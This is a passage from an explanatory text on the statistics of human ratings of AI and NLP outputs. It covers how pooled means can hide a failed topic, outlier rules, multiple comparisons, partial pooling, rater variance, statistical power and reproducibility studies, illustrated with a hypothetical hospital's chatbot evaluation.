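A graph with one dot for each rating gives the same information. Many ratings fall on the same whole number, so the dots need to be stacked or moved slightly apart (jittered). *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) tested jittered dots and other graphs of social outcomes. People agreed more strongly with statements that blamed differences between groups on personal traits when a graph showed only each group's average than when it showed how much individuals varied within each group. Readers may make a similar mistake about chatbots and assume that every answer is as good as the average, though the study did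 not test this.

Lines connecting each physician's ratings of the two chatbots would also show which one each physician preferred, which neither the counts nor separate dots can show. With only 100 ratings, the hospital could publish them all in a table with a row for each answer and a column for each physician. Other researchers could then calculate any of these summaries.

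## How a pooled summary can hide a condition that failed

When ratings from all topics, prompts and raters are pooled into one mean and SD, a system that is mediocre on every topic can have the same summary as one that is good on most topics and dangerous on one.

### Two systems with the same summary

Suppose the hospital tests two new systems, A and B, by asking each system one question on each of eight topics. The five physicians rate every answer for accuracy, so each topic is a condition with five ratings per system.

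| Topic | System A | Mean | System B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.6 |
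| 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3.8 |
| All 40 ratings | | 3.68 ± 1.07 | | 3.68 ± 1.07 |

The two summaries are exactly the same because each system's ratings add up to 147 and their squared differences from the mean add up to 44.775. If topic 8 is medicine doses for children, all five physicians rejected System A's answer on the topic where a mistake could do the most harm.

The other pooled figures do not help much. The counts of ratings from 1 to 5 are 3, 2, 7, 21 and 7 for System A, and 0, 6, 13, 9 and 12 for System B. Both medians are 4. A has five ratings of 2 or lower and B has six, so A looks slightly safer by share of rejections. A's three ratings of 1 are a warning, but they could also come from one harsh physician on three different topics.

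System A is better than System B on the other seven topics. The hospital might therefore choose A and send questions about children's doses to a pharmacist. It would have no reason to consider this option if it saw only two identical summaries.

### Variation within and between conditions

The sum of squared differences from the overall mean splits exactly into two parts. The within-condition part measures how far the ratings lie from their own topic's mean. The between-condition part measures how far the topic means lie from the overall mean, counting each topic once for every rating it received.

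For System A, the ratings in each of the first seven topics add 2 to the within-condition part, and those in topic 8 add 1.2, for a total of 15.2. The topic means differ from the overall mean of 3.675 by 0.325 in each of the first seven topics and by −2.275 in topic 8. The squares of these eight differences add up to 5.915, and multiplying by the five ratings per topic gives a between-condition part of 29.575.

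| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Within conditions | 15.2 (34%) | 44.4 (99%) |
| Between conditions | 29.575 (66%) | 0.375 (1%) |
| Total | 44.775 | 44.775 |
| Typical SD within a condition | 0.69 | 1.18 |

The SDs in the last row come from dividing the within-condition part by 32 (40 ratings minus the eight means calculated from them) and taking the square root. The physicians mostly agree about System A's answers but disagree about every one of System B's.

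A large between-condition share shows that the conditions differ, but not which ones scored high or low. If every rating of System A were reversed, so that 1 became 5 and 2 became 4, the share would still be 66%, but the system would be excellent on one topic and poor on seven. The hospital therefore also has to look at the mean for each topic.

### A breakdown that overturned the average

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared translations of 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given families for care after leaving hospital. The researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections. Microsoft's translation software and professional translators each translated every section into four languages. Other translators, who did not know which version they were reading, rated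 the severity of any errors from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect on care). The study counted a rating of 3 or lower as a clinically important error.

| Language | Mean, AI | Mean, professionals | Important errors, AI | Important errors, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.66 | 4.69 | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 3.59 | 4.42 | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 3.45 | 4.35 | 52% | 20% |
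| Somali | 2.43 | 4.47 | 92% | 13% |
| All four | 3.53 ± 1.28 | 4.48 ± 0.88 | 48% | 13% |

A hospital that saw only the last row would probably reject the software for every language. But in Spanish, its errors were no more serious than the professionals', although its writing was less fluent. A less cautious hospital might accept a mean of 3.53 and hand out Somali instructions with an important error in nearly every section. Differences between languages account for about 38% of the variance in the software's ratings.

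The low Somali mean reflects poor translation by the software rather than harsh raters. Different people rated each language, but the same Somali raters gave the professional translations a mean of 4.47, close to the professional means in the other languages.

The Spanish result could also hide failures. Eight of the 34 complete sets of instructions from the software contained at least one important error, as did four of the 34 from the professionals. Martos and colleagues found no significant difference, but 34 sets from each source are too few to rule out a real difference.

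A high average can also hide milder differences. *Clinical Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* compares three chatbots' answers to questions about haemorrhoids. Gemini scored 4.80 ± 0.41 overall and 5.00 ± 0.00 on the eight basic questions. The published test statistics imply that there were 25 questions. If each score was a whole number, Gemini must have received twenty 5s and five 4s, with all five 4s on the other 17 questions, some of which were about rectal bleeding. DeepSeek averaged 4.12 overall and 4.37 on the basic questions, so it must have averaged about 4.0 on the rest.

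Pooling can even reverse a comparison if the systems are tested on different mixes of conditions. Suppose one chatbot averages 4.5 on eight easy questions and 2.5 on two hard ones, while another averages 4.8 on two easy questions and 3.0 on eight hard ones. The second is better on both kinds, but its pooled mean is lower, at 3.36 compared with 4.1. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It could not happen with Systems A and B, because both have five ratings on every topic.

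*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses the same name for a related result. It examines whether training a language model to be less biased in one respect makes it more biased in others. The pooled analysis showed no such harm, but when the researchers separated questions by context, bias in ambiguous contexts was significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

Measures of agreement can hide as much as means do. In the clock-drawing audit, GPT-5's high overall agreement hid its errors at both ends of the scale. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) groups texts by how well human raters agreed. On every criterion in three test sets, raters reached only partial or low consensus on more than a third of the texts. A single agreement coefficient would not show this.

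### Why outlier rules miss a failed condition

A researcher who tests many conditions may prefer an automatic check to reading every mean. A common rule flags any value more than three SDs from the average. System A's mean for topic 8 is 2.275 below the average of its eight topic means, and the SD of those means is 0.92. The distance is therefore 2.47 SDs, so the rule does not flag the topic.

It could not have done so, however bad the answer was. If one value lies a distance *d* from the mean of *n* values, the other *n* − 1 differences must add up to *d* in the opposite direction. Their squares are smallest when all of them are equal, and then add up to *d*² ÷ (*n* − 1). The total of all the squares is at least *d*² × *n* ÷ (*n* − 1), so the SD is at least *d* × √*n* ÷ (*n* − 1). It follows that

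largest possible standardised deviation = (*n* − 1) ÷ √*n*.

| Number of conditions | Largest possible standardised deviation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 2.85 |
| 11 | 3.02 |
| 20 | 4.25 |

A three-SD rule cannot flag any condition when there are ten or fewer. This is true even if the software divides by *n* when it calculates the SD. A condition can then be at most √(*n* − 1) SDs from the mean, which is exactly 3 for ten conditions, and the rule requires more than 3. Iglewicz and Hoaglin explain in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (1993) that an extreme value inflates the SD used to judge it.

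System A's mean of 1.4 on topic 8 has the largest standardised deviation possible with eight conditions, 2.47, because the other seven means are identical. A mean of 3.9 on that topic would have the same standardised deviation. Two failures would be even harder to detect. If A had averaged 1.4 on two topics and 4.0 on six, each failed topic would be only 1.6 SDs below the average.

Applying the rule to all 40 ratings does not work either. The formula would allow deviations of more than 6 SDs, but the five-point scale is too narrow for them. A rating of 1 is only 2.5 pooled SDs below System A's mean.

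Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a score based on medians, which one or two extreme values barely affect. The score is a value's difference from the median, multiplied by 0.6745 and divided by the median of the absolute differences. A score beyond 3.5 in either direction deserves investigation. For System A, seven of the eight means equal the median, so the divisor is zero and the score is undefined. If those seven had been 3.8, 3.8, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.2 and 4.2, the failed topic would have scored −8.8.

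Another option is Grubbs' test, which the American standards agency NIST describes. Its cut-off depends on the number of values. For eight values at the 5% level, the cut-off is about 2.13, so the test would flag topic 8, but it would also flag a harmless 3.9 beside seven 4.0s.

All these rules compare conditions only with one another. If a system failed on all eight topics, no topic would be an outlier. For a hospital that requires a mean of at least 3 on every topic, comparing each mean with 3 is a simpler and more useful check.

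### Conditions that look bad by chance

Looking at each condition separately carries the opposite risk, because with only five ratings per condition, one may look bad by chance. System B's topic means (3.6 to 3.8) are more even than real data would usually be. If B's 40 ratings were shuffled at random among the eight topics, the lowest topic mean would typically be about 3.0, and the hospital could easily conclude that B had a weak topic when the low mean was due to chance.

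System A's failure is much too large for this explanation. All five physicians rated A's answer on topic 8 lower than any of A's other answers. If the topics were really alike, each of the other four physicians would have a one-in-eight chance of giving their lowest rating to the same topic as the first physician. All five would agree in only one of every 8⁴, or 4,096, panels. This calculation works even if some physicians are stricter than others, because it compares each physician's ratings only with that physician's other ratings.

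Testing every condition separately makes false alarms more likely. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives the calculation for eight independent tests at the 5% level. If there are no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each condition would need a p-value below about 0.006. This prevents most false alarms but misses more real failures. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

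Gelman and colleagues compare corrections for multiple comparisons using a programme for premature babies at eight sites. The programme's effect was significant at seven sites without correction, at six after controlling the false discovery rate, and at five after the Bonferroni correction.

A hospital may also examine its ratings by question length, language or time of day, and each new grouping adds chances of a false alarm. If the hospital chooses the conditions before seeing any ratings, it knows how many tests it will run.

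A small translation study shows how much these details can matter. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) had three tools translate four texts into three languages, with one translator rating each language. The overall means were 3.79 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Microsoft Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. In Albanian, ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19. The p-value for that difference is 0.01 in one place in the paper and below 0.001 in others. If the researchers had not already corrected these p-values, only the smaller one meets the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0056 for nine comparisons (three pairs of tools in each of three languages).

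### Six models with one or two outputs each

The risk of misreading small cells is greatest when a study has both few outputs and few raters. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether "skills", packages of instructions and analysis tools, improve AI research plans. The researchers asked six language models to plan a study of which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy, and collected 9 plans made without the skills and 12 made with them. Two experts rated every plan on seven-point items without knowing how it had been made.

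Mean overall quality was 5.11 without the skills and 5.50 with them, a gain of 0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.90). Results varied widely across models.

| Model | Plans without skills | Plans with skills | Change in expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 2 | +1.25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1 | 2 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 2 | 2 | +0.25 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2 | 2 | +0.25 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 2 | 0.00 |
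| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 2 | −0.25 |

Claude's decline is weak evidence that the average hid a model the skills had harmed, because Claude's mean with the skills comes from only four ratings (two experts each rated two plans). If one expert had rated one of those plans a point higher, the decline would have disappeared. The two experts' ratings of the same plan differed by 0.67 on average, which is also more than the overall gain.

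A rough calculation suggests that chance could explain all the differences between models in how much the skills changed their ratings. The published effect size implies that the plans' average ratings had an SD of about 0.53. The standard error of a change is therefore about 0.53 when it is based on two plans with skills and two without, and about 0.65 when there is only one plan without skills. If the skills helped all six models equally, the largest and smallest changes would typically be about 1.5 points apart, which matches the actual gap of 1.5 between GPT-5.4 and Claude.

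Yao and colleagues suggest that Claude's plans were already strong and that the skills made them more complicated. This may be true, but the evidence for any decline is too weak to need an explanation. The researchers do warn that the results for individual models are descriptive and that they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The breakdown is still a useful check on the average. The mean change for the five models other than GPT-5.4 is only 0.15. The researchers work for AIPOCH, the company that maintains the skills they tested. Hiding the source of each plan protected the ratings from bias, but not the choice of task or the interpretation of the results, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

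### Ways to report and check conditions

The simplest remedy is a table that gives, for every condition, the mean and the number of ratings at each of the five points. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) reports an overall average of 23.15 out of 24 for 81 outputs, but also gives the average and lowest score for each language. Cantonese scored lowest on both, so its outputs may need more human review. The lowest score can reveal even one poor output, but it tends to fall as a group gets larger, which makes it hard to compare across groups of different sizes.

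The rows of such a table can be qualities instead of topics. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, physicians rated answers from Kenyan clinicians and five language models on 11 qualities. The clinicians matched the models on avoiding demographic and socio-economic bias, but their answers had only an 11% chance of being rated 4 or higher for including all critical information. The models' chances were above 90% on every quality. A single average over the 11 qualities would hide where the clinicians most needed help.

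A dot plot with one column per condition shows the same information. With 40 ratings, the five low dots in System A's last column would be hard to miss. Readers are less reliable when the pattern is subtle. Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe an experiment in which students looked for one outlier among ten numbers. The students did much better when the numbers were in order, which is a reason to sort the columns by their means. But they seemed to judge the largest number by its distance from the next one and ignore the overall spread. A reader of a dot plot could likewise mistake a chance gap between two columns for a failure.

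If a paper has room for one more number, the mean of the worst condition is a good choice, provided it comes with an interval. For System A's topic 8, the usual 95% interval runs from the bottom of the scale to 2.1. The hospital picked this topic because its mean was the lowest of eight, so a Bonferroni correction is appropriate. It raises the upper end to 2.7, which is still below the midpoint. System B's lowest mean is 3.6, but for the topics rated 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5, the uncorrected interval starts at 1.9. Five ratings are therefore enough to show that A failed on a topic, but not that B did well on all of them.

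The worst mean also tends to exaggerate the problem, since a condition is more likely to come last if chance lowered its ratings. Repeating the measurement corrects this, as a dispute about skills for AI agents illustrates. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and software on 87 tasks, with and without skills. The skills raised the average success rate by 16.6 percentage points but lowered it on 13 tasks. After reading records of the agents' work, the researchers attributed the losses to skills that prescribed needlessly heavy methods or replaced better methods.

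Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 8,769 runs from the same project. Each combination had at most three runs per task with the skills and three without. Zhang and Long set aside one run of each kind and used the rest to find cases where the skills seemed to do harm. The average loss in those cases was 55.6 points in the runs used to select them, but only 6.9 points in the runs set aside. Most of the apparent harm was due to chance, although the interval for the remaining loss, from 0.7 to 12.9 points, suggests some of it was real.

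No single task had a significant loss, but with so few runs Zhang and Long could reliably detect only losses larger than about 24 to 30 points. They also tested using the skills only in the cases where the skills had seemed to help. On the runs they had set aside, this scored 1.65 points lower than always using the skills.

To repeat a suspect condition, the hospital asks for new ratings and reports them separately, because the old ratings are what made the condition look suspect. Physicians who re-rate System A's answer about children's doses can confirm that the answer is bad. To learn whether System A is bad at the topic, the hospital also needs its answers to other questions about children's doses.

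Partial pooling uses the other conditions to improve the estimate for each one. It moves every condition's mean towards the overall mean, and moves the least certain ones furthest. In its simplest form, the new estimate is

overall mean + *w* × (condition mean − overall mean), where *w* = *V*c ÷ (*V*c + *V*w ÷ *n*).

Here *V*c is the variance of the true condition means, *V*w is the variance of ratings within a condition, and *n* is the number of ratings per condition. The formula has the same form as the one for a physician who combines her expectation with what she reads.

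For System A, *V*w is 0.475. The observed topic means have a variance of 0.845, of which noise accounts for 0.475 ÷ 5, or 0.095. That leaves 0.75 for *V*c, so *w* is 0.89 and the estimate for topic 8 rises only from 1.4 to 1.7. System B's topic means vary less than expected from noise alone, so *V*c and *w* are zero, and the estimate for every topic is the overall mean of 3.7. The six models in the skills study would likewise all get the average estimate, so Claude's estimated change would turn from a small loss into the average gain.

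Gelman and colleagues prefer partial pooling to correcting p-values. A correction widens the intervals but leaves an exaggerated estimate unchanged, whereas partial pooling moves the estimate itself toward the average. They would fit a full Bayesian model, which also allows for uncertainty about *V*c. This matters with eight conditions, because estimating *V*c as exactly zero does not prove that System B's topics are all alike.

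Partial pooling assumes that the conditions are similar enough for each to provide information about the others. This is reasonable for eight ordinary medical topics, but less so if one of them fails for a reason the others don't share, such as a missing table of doses. Partial pooling would then make a real failure look milder. This distortion shrinks with more ratings. With 148 sections in each language, partial pooling would raise the Somali mean of 2.43 by only about 0.01.

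## How far a small panel's result carries over to other raters and outputs

New ratings can show whether a suspect result was due to chance, but most papers report only one panel's ratings of one set of outputs. Readers have to guess whether the ratings would be similar with other raters and outputs. That guess is risky when the panel is small, mainly because different raters might score differently.

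### Two samples in one study

The hospital's five physicians are a sample of the physicians it could have asked, and its ten questions are a sample of the questions patients might ask. A different sample of either would have changed the mean. If *R* raters each rate the same *I* outputs once, and both are random samples, the variance of a system's mean is

rater variance ÷ *R* + output variance ÷ *I* + residual variance ÷ (*R* × *I*).

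Rater variance comes from differences in severity, output variance from differences in quality, and residual variance from everything else, such as slips. The standard error of the mean is the square root of the total. If the three variances are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.64, the results are as follows.

| Raters | Outputs | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.29 |
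| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.30 |

With three raters and 100 outputs, differences in severity between raters make up 95% of the variance of the mean rating. Adding 900 outputs can reduce only the remaining 5%, so the standard error hardly changes. The hospital's 50 ratings of each chatbot give as precise an estimate of its mean as 300 ratings from three people.

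A researcher who treats the 300 ratings as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.06, about a fifth of the real one. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this mistake matters. The study used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, and simulated two models, one made worse by scrambling 30% of its responses. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for every conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one, and 0.045 when it kept each person's ratings together. For social media comments rated in batches, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. These labels were for safety and toxicity rather than text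 quality, but the same error is possible wherever one person rates many outputs.

### Raters who score both systems

The difference between two systems' mean ratings is often more reliable than the means themselves. When every physician rates both chatbots, a physician's severity cancels out of this difference, but a preference for one chatbot remains. The two panels below have the same means, 3.5 for chatbot 1 and 3.0 for chatbot 2.

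| Physician | Panel that differs only in severity | Difference | Panel that differs in preference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.5 and 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 and 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 3.5 and 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 and 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 2.5 and 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 and 3.0 | −0.5 |

When the physicians differ only in severity, all three rate chatbot 1 half a point higher. When they differ in preference, chatbot 1 still leads by half a point on average, but the standard error of that lead is 0.58, and a fourth physician could easily reverse the order. Having these three rate more answers would not help, because Cleo would still prefer chatbot 2.

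If both chatbots answer the same questions, the difficulty of the questions cancels in the same way. The variance of the difference between the two means is then

preference variance ÷ *R* + question variance ÷ *I* + 2 × residual variance ÷ (*R* × *I*).

Preference variance measures how much raters differ in the gap they see between the systems, and question variance measures how much that gap changes from question to question.

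Differences in rater severity don't cancel out when different raters score each system. *ExAtlas* (2026), which tests software that suggests experiments to link earlier studies in social science, randomly assigned each of six raters to one of two methods. If three people rated each method and severity had a variance of 0.25, severity alone would give the difference between the methods' mean ratings a standard error of 0.41. Random assignment favors neither method on average, but it does little to balance severity among only six raters. If three of them are strict, there is a one-in-ten chance that all three rate the same method.

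People who rate both systems tire or change their standards as they go. If they always see one system's answers first, they rate that system when they are fresher. Showing the answers in random order largely solves this.

### One score from each rater

Sometimes each rater contributes only one score, either because there is one output or because the researcher has averaged each person's ratings. The width of the usual 95% confidence interval then depends only on the number of raters and the SD of their scores.

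| Raters | Half-width of the interval for the mean, if the SD is 1 | 95% interval for the true SD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.52 to 6.28 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.83 |

For three raters with a mean of 3.7, the interval runs from 1.2 to 6.2, which covers almost the whole scale and extends more than a point past its top. An observed SD of 1.0 from three raters is also compatible with a true SD half that size or several times larger. The half-widths already allow for this uncertainty, but the SD from a three-person pilot could badly mislead a researcher who uses it to plan a larger study.

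Both sets of intervals assume that the scores come from a bell curve. Single five-point ratings never do, and the table includes SD values above 2, the largest true SD possible on a five-point scale. The assumption can also make intervals too narrow. If 80% of physicians would give an answer a 5 and the other 20%, who recognise a dangerous error, would give it a 1, the true mean is 4.2. A panel of three has a 51% chance of giving all 5s, which produces an SD of zero and an interval from 5 to 5. In this example, the "95%" interval contains the true mean for only 48% of three-person panels, 67% of five-person panels and 89% of ten-person panels.

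Averages over many outputs follow a bell curve more closely than single ratings do, but they can still be far from one if raters split into groups with different views, as two of the psychiatrists seemed to do over disclaimers.

### How many raters studies use

Small panels were already normal before large language models. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of four raters and 100 outputs among 89 conference papers from 2018, with the number of outputs ranging from 2 to 5,400. Only 55% of the papers with a human evaluation gave the number of participants, so the true median number of raters may differ. In 83% of the papers that described the design, every rater saw every output, so differences in rater severity usually cancelled out when systems were compared.

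Pandita and colleagues describe three to five ratings per item as standard practice in 2026. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) had two doctoral students and an experienced researcher score 40 machine-written literature surveys. Their average Cohen's kappa was above 0.80, which is unusually high. This is good evidence that these three raters applied the scoring guide similarly, but researchers with other backgrounds might apply it differently.

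Readers often cannot tell which other raters a panel might represent. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported how well raters knew the language for only 24% of tasks. Mei and colleagues call it "exceedingly rare" for researchers to work out in advance how large a sample they need.

### The smallest difference a panel can detect

To choose a sample size, researchers estimate statistical power, the chance that a study finds a real difference, and usually aim for 80%. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated power for studies that compare generated texts. They first reviewed papers from a large 2019 conference, where 57% of the experiments with rating scales collected three ratings per output and 69% used 100 outputs or fewer. They then estimated how much raters and outputs varied in several large datasets with many raters,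 and simulated new studies with the same variation.

In most of the datasets, raters varied a lot. With three raters and 100 outputs, a simulated study had adequate power only if one system was better by at least 0.8 points on a five-point scale (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1). Even with the least variable raters, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the five-point scale required ten or more ratings for each of 100 outputs.

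Putting the variances for the more variable raters into the formula for a difference gives nearly the same answer, and shows what would help.

| Raters | Outputs | Smallest difference with 80% power, in points on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.44 |

These raters' preferences for one system over the other varied with an SD of 0.44 points. With three raters and 100 outputs, this variation accounts for 86% of the variance, which is why ten times as many outputs reduce the variance so little.

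Small panels probably do worse than Card and colleagues estimated, because they counted a difference as significant if it exceeded 1.96 standard errors, the cut-off for large samples. With only three raters, the correct cut-off is close to 4.30 when preferences dominate. They also assumed that ratings follow a bell curve, which they acknowledge is imperfect. Howcroft and Rieser later ran simulations that treat ratings as ordered categories.

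Low power also distorts significant results. Card and colleagues give the example of a system that 65% of people prefer to its rival. A study of 100 people would find a significant preference more than 80% of the time. With 25 people the chance is about 30%, and at least 18 of them (72%) have to choose the better system for the result to be significant, so any study of that size that finds a significant preference for it overstates the preference. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) points out that the problem grows as systems improve, because the texts of two good systems differ less often and more subtly.

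### More outputs or more ratings of each

Researchers with a fixed budget must choose between rating many outputs once and rating fewer outputs several times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated by two people. By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations based on seven datasets that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could be a better use of the same budget.

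The results are less contradictory than they seem, because the number of ratings per output can differ from the number of raters. Five physicians could all rate the same 20 answers, or each rate a different 20. Both plans take 100 ratings, and with the variances from the first table, the standard error of the mean is 0.26 for the shared answers and 0.24 for the different ones. Giving each physician different answers is therefore slightly better for estimating a system's average, but it doesn't show whether they would have agreed about any answer. The simulations that favoured many responses considered the variation among people's responses as well as items.

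One study appears to show that very few outputs are enough to represent a larger set. In *An Empirical Study on the Number of Items in Human Evaluation*, González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues had three people rate 273 machine-written weather descriptions on a five-point scale. They kept the 246 texts on which at least two raters broadly agreed, drew many random subsets, and tested whether the scores in each subset differed from those in the full set. When the subsets contained 24 texts, fewer than 10% of them differed significantly, for every rater and for five simulated types of rater.

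That is weaker evidence than it seems. The test had a significance level of 10%, so it should flag about 10% of random subsets even when nothing is wrong. A subset that passes can still have an imprecise average. With an SD of 1, the mean of 24 texts has a standard error of 0.2. González-Corbelle and colleagues say that their number does not generalise to other evaluations. More importantly, they compared each rater's scores with the same rater's other scores. The three raters' overall kappa was only 0.22, so a fourth person's ratings could have differed considerably, however many texts the first three had read.

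*PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, calculates how many raters it needs instead of following custom. Its plan begins with a pilot on 30 drawings to estimate how closely two raters agree. The researchers then use the formula for the reliability of averaged ratings to find how many ratings per drawing would give a reliability of 0.75. For creativity, seven would be enough if the estimated agreement were exactly right. The researchers used the lower end of the estimate's uncertainty range instead, which gave 12. This makes the scores of individual drawings reliable, but the precision of a model's average still depends on how many different people supply the ratings.

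### What happened when researchers repeated evaluations

The most direct way to learn whether a result carries over is to repeat the study with new raters. ReproHum, an international project, set out to do this for published evaluations of language systems. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, report that only 13% of the papers they examined were suitable to repeat. The project often could not obtain the details it needed.

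Laboratories have since repeated some of the experiments. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest round, which is probably the last of its series, with eight repeats of six experiments.

| What raters judged | Raters in the original and in each repeat | Pairs of systems in the same order as before |
|---|---|---|
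| Readability of questions about children's stories, from 1 to 5 | 5 and 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a scientific definition contains an error | 2 and 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Which summaries are most and least informative | 7 and 7 | 6 of 6 |
| How well a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 and 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Which of two summaries is better overall | 4 and 4 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
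| Which of two texts is closer in meaning to the original | Unknown and 120 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |

The readability experiment is the only one with a five-point scale, and its results are much as the formulas predict. The new panel's means were lower for all three sources of questions, falling from 4.71 to 3.85 for the system under test, from 4.08 to 3.14 for an older system and from 4.95 to 4.38 for human writers. The order stayed the same, and the tested system's lead over the older one barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.71, so either panel could have shown which system was better. But if a school required a mean of at least 4, all three sources would have passed with the original raters and only the human writers with the new ones.

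The average drop was 0.8 points, but with a rater variance of 0.25, the means of two random five-person panels would typically differ by only about 0.3. The two laboratories may therefore have recruited different kinds of people, and a confidence interval calculated from either panel would not include this uncertainty.

In the original study of scientific definitions, both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. A new pair of raters found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%, so no system was clearly best. Belz and colleagues then had language models do the same task, and they ranked the systems in the original order. The new pair may have been unusual, but agreement between the models and the first pair does not prove that either was right.

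Belz and colleagues list 26 experiments from three rounds of the series, held from 2023 to 2025. They measure how far apart the original and repeated scores are relative to their mean, and treat values up to about 10 as good and those above about 30 as poor. Of 14 experiments with seven or more raters, 13 had values below 23. Results for smaller panels were far less predictable. When three people rated texts for redundancy on a three-point scale, the value was 2.8, one of the best in the series, but when two people counted redundancies, it was 150.

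These experiments differ in more than the number of raters. Many of the larger panels had an easier task, such as choosing the better of two texts, and Belz and colleagues also found better results where raters had only a few possible answers. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) note in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* that identical experiments can give different results because the evaluators or the items vary. Mistakes in running a study are another cause, and a larger panel would not fix them.

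A small panel's conclusions can also hold when a study is repeated. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated a study in which three raters ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts for 40 claims. The numbers shifted slightly, but the main conclusions about the systems stayed the same.

### When a small expert panel is enough

Few people can judge whether an answer about a child's medicine is safe, and those who can have little time to rate chatbots. General readers are a poor substitute because they can miss problems that experts spot. But van der Lee and colleagues cite evidence that experts' judgements predict those of ordinary readers only to a limited extent, so pharmacists' ratings are weak evidence of whether patients will understand an answer.

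A shortage of experts can explain why a panel is small, but it doesn't make the panel's mean more precise. It does justify relying on a few people for claims that others can check. If one pharmacist shows that a chatbot recommended ten times the correct dose, a hospital can check the dose in a reference book and doesn't need four more pharmacists to confirm that the answer is dangerous. It can't check a mean accuracy rating of 3.7 that way.

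A very large difference can also be clear with a few raters. If three physicians rate one chatbot higher than another by 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 points, the 95% interval for the average difference runs from 1.3 to 3.7. The hospital can reasonably conclude that the first chatbot is better, but it can't tell by how much. This conclusion depends on the bell-curve assumption. Without it, the hospital knows only that all three physicians preferred the same chatbot, which would happen a quarter of the time if each had tossed a coin. At least six raters would have to agree unanimously for that probability to fall below 5%.

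Van der Lee and colleagues think that many evaluations of generated text are early research with no firm hypothesis to test, and they would rather see researchers explore such data than run significance tests on it. A panel of three can show that an item is ambiguous or that a chatbot seems weak on one topic, which suggests what a larger study should measure. The larger study needs new ratings and, preferably, a plan published in advance.

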